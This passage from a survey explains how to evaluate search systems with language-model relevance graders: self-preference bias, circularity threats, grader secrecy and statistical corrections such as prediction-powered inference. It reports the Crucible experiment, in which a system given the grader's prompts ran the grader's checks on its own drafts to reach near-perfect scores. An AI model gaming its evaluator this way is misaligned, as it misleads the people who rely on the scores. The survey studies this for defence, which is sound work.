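But the sorted list has a circular advantage, because the assessors' labels both ordered it and scored it. A second human assessor would probably also rate it lower. BM25 is a fairer comparison because it is the only real system in the test that doesn't use a language model. RankT5's lead over BM25 in 2019 was 0.225 by the assessors' labels and 0.204 by Gemini's, and most of the other leads were also similar or slightly smaller by Gemini's labels. This doesn't rule out bias, because scores close to 1 leave less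 room for a lead. But the main result reflects a difference between Gemini's labels and the assessors' about the ideal order more than a bias towards systems that use language models.

The two pairwise rerankers give a more direct hint of bias, because they differ only in the model they use. With Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, the reranker that uses Gemini 1.5 Flash scored significantly higher in both years. The difference was not significant with the assessors' labels, which put the other reranker slightly ahead in 2020. Gemini 1.5 Flash may still be the better reranker, but labels from a model in the same family aren't enough to show that.

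Balog and colleagues also tested whether language-model graders favour text that a model wrote. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages from 4,000 query-passage pairs, spread evenly over the four human grades, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded both versions. The rewritten passages got slightly more low grades than the originals, so the test showed no sign of favouritism. However, it used only one rewriting model and one grading model, both from the same family, and the rewriting was meant to preserve each passage's content.

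Studies of generated answers have found the opposite. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged answers to medical questions ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. The results may differ because a model that writes an answer chooses the facts as well as the style, whereas a model that rewrites a passage keeps someone else's facts. For search, this bias would matter most when the corpus contains many pages that models wrote from scratch.

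### Rerankers used as graders

Meng and colleagues provide stronger evidence that graders favour related rankers. They built eight graders from rerankers in three families and used each to score BM25 and all eight rerankers. Every grader tended to give the highest scores to its own reranker and to others in its family. For example, the graders based on RankLLaMA-7B and RankLLaMA-13B each ranked their own reranker first and the other second.

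A reranker used as a grader is almost guaranteed to give itself a high score. Its labels come from its own ranking scores, so its list always places the passages labelled relevant above the rest. The results for other rerankers are more informative. Graders from the monoT5 and RankLLaMA families rated each other's rerankers second-best, and rated the Rank1 family much lower, sometimes close to BM25. Under the human labels, Rank1 also scored below the other two families on most comparisons, but well above BM25. Unlike the other two families, Rank1 writes out its reasoning before it decides.

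The model graders were biased against Rank1, an unfamiliar kind of system, and missing human labels may also have lowered its scores. Across the 2019, 2020 and 2021 collections, 15% to 24% of Rank1-7B's top ten results were unjudged, compared with 2% to 4% of RankLLaMA-7B's.

Rank1 was also the best of the three families at grading but not at ranking, which complicates the claim that the two are the same task. Missing labels may explain part of this. Another possible reason is that most of Rank1's scores are very close to 0 or 1. Such scores are enough to label a passage relevant or irrelevant, but they may not order the relevant passages well.

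### Less obvious routes

A developer can fit a system to a grader even if the system never runs that grader, either by training a reranker on the grader's labels or by trying many versions and keeping the one the grader scores highest. Balog and colleagues note that Microsoft has retrained parts of Bing on labels from a language model.

Dietz and colleagues list 14 such threats to an evaluation's validity, each with a way to measure it and a safeguard. Five of them bear directly on circularity:

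| Threat | How to measure it | Suggested safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's output influences the system's design or training | Compare the ranking of affected systems with a human ranking | Independent human labels |
| Developers tune a system to one grader | Score it with several different metrics | Several metrics and some human labels |
| Researchers validated the grader only on older systems | Repeat the validation with recent systems | Collect new systems regularly and add their results to the pool |
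| Assessors accept a model's labels without checking | Compare their labels with those of people who saw no model labels | Insert wrong labels and see whether assessors notice |
| A model can guess the human material that developers aren't supposed to see | Have a model predict it, then check whether the predictions change the ranking | Choose material that is harder to guess |

For most of these threats, nobody has measured the size of the effect in retrieval. The third threat is easy to overlook. UMBRELA's agreement with people at TREC 2024 was measured mostly on systems that didn't contain a grader, and the simulation suggests that agreement would be lower for systems that do.

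### Using a grader from another family

The simplest defence is to grade with a model unrelated to any of the systems being tested. This need not reduce accuracy much, since *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* found that DeepSeek V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o with UMBRELA's prompt. Valence, an AI coaching company, did something similar after its grader produced inflated scores. According to Dietz and colleagues, it now uses separate models to write and score its coaching conversations, and calibrates the scores against human labels.

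Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *DoGMaTiQ* that using a different model family helped protect an automatic evaluation of written reports from a system built to exploit such evaluations. They also tied the evaluation closely to source documents and credit the combination, so it is unclear how much the different model contributed.

A grader with a different name from the system under test isn't necessarily independent of it. Rank1 learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1 model, so DeepSeek V3 would be a questionable grader for it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that models judging generated answers favour other models that behave like them. Meng and colleagues' results show a similar preference across families of rerankers.

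When several graders vote, Dietz and colleagues suggest leaving out any grader related to the system being scored. But if a different grader drops out for each system, the systems are no longer scored against the same labels. Balog and colleagues advise using one grading set-up for every system in a comparison. A team can follow both recommendations by excluding every grader related to any of the systems, although that may leave few to choose from.

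### Keeping labels or graders secret

Developers can't tune a system to human labels they haven't seen. Balog and colleagues recommend having people check a representative sample of the results, even when a model does most of the grading. The sample must include results from the new system, because a model that agrees with people on older systems' results may not agree with them on the new ones. It must also cover more queries than the 27 that people judged in full at TREC 2024. Statistical methods can combine a small human sample with many model labels, but the methods need human labels that the model didn't influence.

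Organisers can also keep the grader secret. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much developers could gain if such secrets leaked. Its system, Crucible, wrote reports with citations for 19 requests. TREC assessors had prepared 10 to 20 questions and answers for each request without a model's help, and Llama 3.3 70B checked how many of them each report covered.

Crucible could reach near-perfect scores when given the grader's prompts or the assessors' questions. With the prompts, it ran the grader's checks on its own draft and removed the sentences that failed. Giving it all the questions simulated a model that predicts them perfectly, which real systems probably can't do. But Crucible did predict some questions without being given them, including one about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson.

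The experiment supports keeping the grader secret, but secrecy offers only limited protection. Clarke and Dietz's run did well at TREC without using UMBRELA's prompt, so a developer who guesses roughly how the grader works can still benefit. Secrecy also makes results harder to reproduce, and Balog and colleagues want researchers to publish the model version, prompt and settings. Organisers could publish these details after a competition, but anyone who reused the collection later would then know the grader.

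### Are human labels a better standard?

Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* that banning model graders is a false solution. Most of them work at Microsoft, which uses such graders in Bing. They say the real standard is the judgement of the person who needed the information, if that person also knows the subject. Other assessors, human or model, only guess what that person would find useful. When a model's ranking differs from that of these human assessors, the difference alone doesn't show which is wrong.

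Human evaluations have misled researchers before. In the early years of TREC's Web Track, several teams concluded that links between pages didn't help search, although links are extremely useful in real web search. The track's tasks and definition of relevance didn't match what people do on the web.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats every disagreement with TREC's assessors as a model's error, but a weaker reply to the objection that the test is circular. Accurate labels reduce the harm from circularity without making the test informative. A system that copies its grader scores close to 1 whether the grader is right 60% or 95% of the time, so its score doesn't show how useful it is to searchers.

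Thomas and colleagues accept this risk and suggest two ways to handle it. One is to include the system's running cost in the evaluation. At a tenth of a cent per passage, grading 100 passages would add about ten cents to every search, which is too much for a web search engine but trivial for a team entering a competition. Practical limits on the cost and speed of the systems being tested would let the grader use more computing power than they do. That advantage will shrink if models keep getting cheaper, and extra computing power doesn't guarantee better judgement.

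Another approach is to let systems catch up with the grader and then improve the grader using judgements from real searchers. Researchers can also test a grader by deliberately making a search system worse. Researchers at Microsoft have switched off features such as spelling correction and checked whether the relevance labels showed the drop in quality. Because they know which version is worse, they can test the grader without first deciding whether people or models are better judges of relevance.

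## How can a small set of human labels correct a large set of model labels?

Researchers can use an imperfect model grader if they can measure its errors. *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2024) does this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023. A model scores a search system on many queries, and people score it on a small random sample. Researchers then use the difference between the human and model scores on that sample to correct the model's average.

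Let M be the system's score on a query by the model's labels and H its score by human labels. If only the model has graded N of the queries, and both have graded another n, then

corrected score = mean of M over the N queries + mean of (H − M) over the n queries

Suppose the average precision@10 over 1,000 queries is 0.70 using the model's labels. On 100 other queries, sampled in the same way, the average is 0.72 using the model's labels and 0.60 using human labels. The model-based average is 0.12 too high on those 100 queries, so the corrected score for the 1,000 queries is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58.

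We can also reach this number by starting from the human average of 0.60 and subtracting 0.02, because the model's scores suggest that the 100 queries were slightly easier than the rest (0.72 against 0.70). *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

The correction comes from a sample, so it is uncertain too. If the two sets of queries are separate random samples, their variances add:

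variance = s(M)² / N + s(H − M)² / n

95% interval = corrected score ± 1.96 × √variance

Here s is the standard deviation across queries. If it is 0.25 for the scores and 0.15 for the differences, the variance is 0.0625 / 1,000 + 0.0225 / 100, and the interval is 0.58 ± 0.033. The 100 human-scored queries alone would give an interval of ± 0.049. Without a model, people would have to score about 217 queries to match the corrected interval. Grading more queries with the model would help little, because even an unlimited number would only narrow the interval to ± 0.029.

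The method works however biased the model is, but it requires random sampling. If people score only last year's queries, or the ones they find easy to judge, the error they measure may not apply to the rest.

Precision@10 needs ten human labels per sampled query, or 1,000 in this example. nDCG@10 needs more labels to build its ideal list. Oosterhuis and colleagues avoided this extra labelling by using DCG@10.

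### When the correction gains nothing

Only errors that vary from query to query widen the interval. If the model scored every query exactly 0.12 too high, the differences between its scores and the human ones would have no spread, and the interval would be only ±0.015. The table varies how closely the model's query scores follow the human ones, keeping the example's sample sizes and a standard deviation of 0.25 for both sets of scores. Human scores alone give an interval of ±0.049.

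| Correlation between model and human scores | Spread of differences | Interval, full correction | Interval, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.15 | ±0.033 | ±0.031 |
| 0.55 | 0.24 | ±0.049 | ±0.042 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | ±0.060 | ±0.047 |
| 0 | 0.35 | ±0.071 | ±0.049 |

Below a correlation of 0.55, the full correction is worse than ignoring the model. The last column uses a later version of the method, which multiplies the adjustment to the human average by a weight. A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 leaves the human average unchanged. In the first row, the best weight is 0.75, so the estimate is 0.60 − 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.585.

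In theory, the best weight never makes the interval wider than human scores alone would. But researchers have to estimate the weight from the same few human labels, and Mani and colleagues show that a poor estimate can make the result less precise than using human scores alone. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the method helps only when the correlation between human and model scores exceeds 1 / √(n − 2), which is 0.19 for 30 human-scored queries and 0.10 for 100. The intervals can also be too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, they contained the true value only 87% of the time. Researchers can largely fix this by estimating the weight on each half of the labels and applying it to the other half, but the correlation then has to be slightly higher for the method to help.

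Good systems are harder to evaluate this way. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can save more than half of the human labels. The proof covers right-or-wrong scores on single answers, so the exact limit doesn't carry over to search metrics. But a similar problem arises when a reranker copies its grader. The reranker's score from the model's labels is then near 1.00 on every query, so the corrected score is simply the human average. This removes the inflation, but the model's labels provide no benefit.

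Amazon has used the method for product search. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) estimated precision over the top four results on a public set of shopping queries. With only 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for 300 more queries reduced it to 3.45, and adding 3,000 instead reduced it to 3.67. The published results for 60,000 conflict. One analysis in *PRECISE* gives 4.45, the same as with human labels alone, while a short follow-up, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026), gives 3.50. Even a standard error of 3.50 could be matched with about 48 human-labelled queries and no model labels.

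Divekar and Majumder also compared an Indian shopping app's existing search with two versions that used a model to rewrite customers' queries. They combined 100 human-labelled queries with about 8,400 model-labelled ones, and a live experiment confirmed their top-ranked version. Without the correction, the model's labels couldn't distinguish between all three. However, the human labels alone already put the winning version ahead of the existing search, by 65.7% to 61.1%, so the result doesn't show how much the model's labels added.

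### Optimistic and pessimistic labels

Prediction-powered inference gives one interval for the average score without using the model's confidence in each grade. Oosterhuis and colleagues' second method uses that confidence to turn each label into a range, so it requires a model that outputs a probability for every grade.

Suppose a model gives a document a 50% chance of grade 0, 30% of grade 1 and 20% of grade 2, so the expected grade is 0.70. To get an optimistic label, the program removes a fixed amount of probability, say 0.3, starting from the lowest grade, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. This raises the expected grade to 1.00. To get a pessimistic label, it does the same starting from the highest grade, which lowers the expected grade to 0.29. If the model were 98% sure of grade 0 and gave the other two grades 1% each, the range would be only 0 to 0.04.

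The program computes DCG@10 once with optimistic labels and once with pessimistic ones to get the two ends of a range. It chooses how much probability to remove by drawing thousands of samples from the human-labelled queries and looking for amounts that put the true score above the range in at most about 2.5% of samples and below it in at most about 2.5%. If the model is much too generous, both ends of the range can come from pessimistic labels. If there are too few human labels for any amount to work, the program returns no range.

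Oosterhuis and colleagues tested both methods by estimating BM25's DCG@10 on two TREC collections. They used labels from Flan-UL2, an open Google model that graded poorly. Its labels gave BM25 a score of 12.93 instead of 8.25 on the Deep Learning data, and 4.32 instead of 2.71 on Robust04, a set of news articles. The table shows how many human-labelled queries each method needed before its 95% intervals contained the true score at least 95% of the time.

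| Method | Deep Learning | Robust04 | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | at least 40 | more than 100 | |
| Prediction-powered inference | under 20 | under 40 | Wider than human labels alone on Deep Learning, similar on Robust04 |
| Optimistic and pessimistic labels | under 30 | under 50 | Narrowest on both |

Prediction-powered inference was therefore more reliable with few labels, but on the Deep Learning data its intervals were wider than the human-only intervals. This fits the arithmetic above, since Flan-UL2's errors probably varied a lot between queries. When the researchers corrupted Flan-UL2's labels further, both methods' intervals still contained the true score at least 95% of the time, but they became wider than the human-only intervals once the labels were worse than uninformative.

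The second method can also give an interval for a single query, which helps show where the model's labels are least certain. If the model's labels were perfect, this method's intervals would shrink almost to nothing, while those from prediction-powered inference would stay wider because they also allow for the chance that the sampled queries are unusual.

### Teaching a grader one assessor's standard

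Both methods correct the average without changing the model's labels. Human labels can instead improve those labels by showing a grader what the assessor of a particular query counted as relevant.

The per-query classifiers that Gienapp and colleagues trained in 2025 need the most human labels, 64 to 256 per query. On TREC's 2020 Deep Learning data, the classifiers agreed with the assessors at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.32 to 0.58 for five prompted models, including GPT-4o. Their advantage was smaller at ranking retrieval systems. For rankings by nDCG@10 on single queries, the average Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.84 to 0.89 for the classifiers and 0.64 to 0.85 for the prompted models. The classifiers were significantly better than the best prompted models in only 5 of 16 tests with nDCG@10, but in all 16 with nDCG@50.

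But 256 labels per query is not a small set. It is more than TREC's assessors averaged for passages in 2019. The alpha values were also calculated on all the labels, which seem to include those for passages the classifiers had trained on. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* tested similar classifiers only on passages they hadn't seen, and on the 2020 data alpha was 0.54 with 16 labels per query and 0.53 with 64. That test used four grades instead of two and different training settings, which may explain part of the lower alpha.

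*Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (Otero and Parapar, 2026) divides a new collection's pool between people and a model. People judge the top three results from each system, and a small Llama model labels the rest of each top ten. Llama works from either judged examples or a written standard that it drafted from the documents people judged relevant.

They then checked whether the combined labels led to the same conclusions as TREC's full labels about which pairs of systems differ significantly. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient between the two sets of conclusions, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. They scored the systems by average precision and report the same trends for nDCG@10.

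| Treatment of documents that people didn't judge | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as irrelevant | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Llama, general instructions only | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Llama, one relevant example | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Llama, written standard | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

With general instructions alone, the model's labels were worse than no labels on all three collections. Adding a single relevant example made them better than no labels on the two passage collections, though the results for many queries depended heavily on which example Llama was given. On TREC-8, counting unjudged documents as irrelevant remained the best choice, probably because so few documents in its pools were relevant. The written standard still did better there than TREC's description of each topic (0.79 against 0.72). When documents are long, the standard also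 keeps the prompt shorter than whole examples would.

The program graders in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* can learn from even fewer labels. Claude Opus 5.5 writes three programs for each query, from a prompt that includes human-labelled passages when they are available. For "when was the salvation army founded", each program checks whether a passage is about the Salvation Army, whether it says when the organisation began, whether the answer is exact, and whether the passage is mainly about this question. A fixed rule turns the results of these checks into a grade, and the final label is the average of the three grades, rounded down.

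The table compares Krippendorff's alpha on passages that no method had seen labels for. "Sonnet" is Claude Sonnet 5.5 grading passages in lists.

| Collection | Programs, no labels | Sonnet, no labels | Programs, 16 labels | Sonnet, 16 labels | Classifier, 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning 2019 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
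| Deep Learning 2021 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Deep Learning 2022 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Deep Learning 2023 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Robust04 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

Sixteen labels per query helped the programs more than they helped Sonnet, and the programs usually did better than Sonnet on short web passages. Sonnet was still better on the two collections of longer documents.

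The rankings of systems improved much less than the labels did. With 16 human labels, the Kendall's tau between the programs' and the human rankings by nDCG@10 was 0.93, 0.94 and 0.93 for 2019, 2020 and 2021. Sonnet, grading one passage at a time with no labels, reached 0.92, 0.95 and 0.90. Some of the programs' gain came from keeping the 16 human grades in the final labels. Inserting those grades into the labels from programs written without them gave 0.90, 0.91 and 0.89, and the remaining difference wasn't statistically significant. All the automatic methods were less reliable on the ten best runs.

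Writing the programs with no labels or with 16 costs $0.17 to $0.49 per query, and they can then grade any number of documents without further model calls. They become cheaper than Sonnet's lists at about 200 to 350 documents per query. However, they mostly check for particular words. The assessor gave a 2 to a passage that explained cold bridging as heat and cold travelling across the uninsulated parts of a wall, but every program gave it a 0 because it didn't contain the phrase "cold bridging". Programs like these could therefore bring back the old pools' bias towards word-matching systems.

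### Where to spend human effort

The two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on which documents people should label. Otero and Parapar got much better results from labelling each system's top three results than from labelling a sample with the same share of relevant documents as the whole pool. For the programs, labelling BM25's top three passages raised alpha by at most 0.03, while labelling four passages, one of each grade, raised it by 0.05 to 0.10. The findings probably differ because labels for top results count directly in the systems' scores, whatever the model learns from them. Teaching a grader requires examples of every grade, but the grades aren't known before labelling, so an assessor would have to keep reading until each grade had turned up.

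Human labels used to teach a grader shouldn't also be used to measure its error, because the grader will look more accurate on them than on other data. Measuring the error takes a separate sample, and the people who label it shouldn't see the model's grades, especially because human help that relied on such grades brought no measurable benefit at TREC 2024.

Sending uncertain cases to people, as DREAM does when its two models still disagree, is a good way to improve labels, but those cases alone give a poor estimate of the model's overall error. Suppose the model's scores are 0.30 too high on 100 uncertain queries and 0.10 too high on the other 900, for an average error of 0.12. If people score only uncertain queries, they will subtract 0.30 and turn a model score of 0.70 into 0.40 instead of 0.58. If they score 50 of each kind, the plain average of the errors is 0.20, which is also too high.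 To get the correct average, they have to weight each group by its share of all the queries, which gives 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.12. This works only if every query had a known chance of selection. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered inference assumes a fixed sampling scheme, though newer versions let researchers choose what to label next as results come in.

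To compare two systems, people should label the documents that the systems rank differently. A document that both systems rank fourth adds the same amount to each DCG@10, so its label can't affect the gap between them. A document ranked ninth by one system and tenth by the other can change the gap by only 0.012 per point of gain, while one ranked second by one system and outside the top ten by the other can change it by 0.63. The human labels have to cover both systems' results, because the model's labels may favour one system. Dorner and colleagues' argument implies that a grader that agrees with people on 90% of yes-or-no labels could still overstate one system's precision by 0.10 and understate the other's by as much.

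For most comparisons of two systems, the best plan is to choose queries at random and have people label every returned document except those both systems place at the same rank. If the systems share six of their top 10 documents, all at the same ranks, people label eight documents per query instead of 14, or 800 instead of 1,400 over 100 queries. The correction then applies to the gap in DCG@10 on each query, and its confidence interval shows whether the gap could be zero. These labels aren't enough to build the ideal list that nDCG@10 requires, and a third system would need its own labels.
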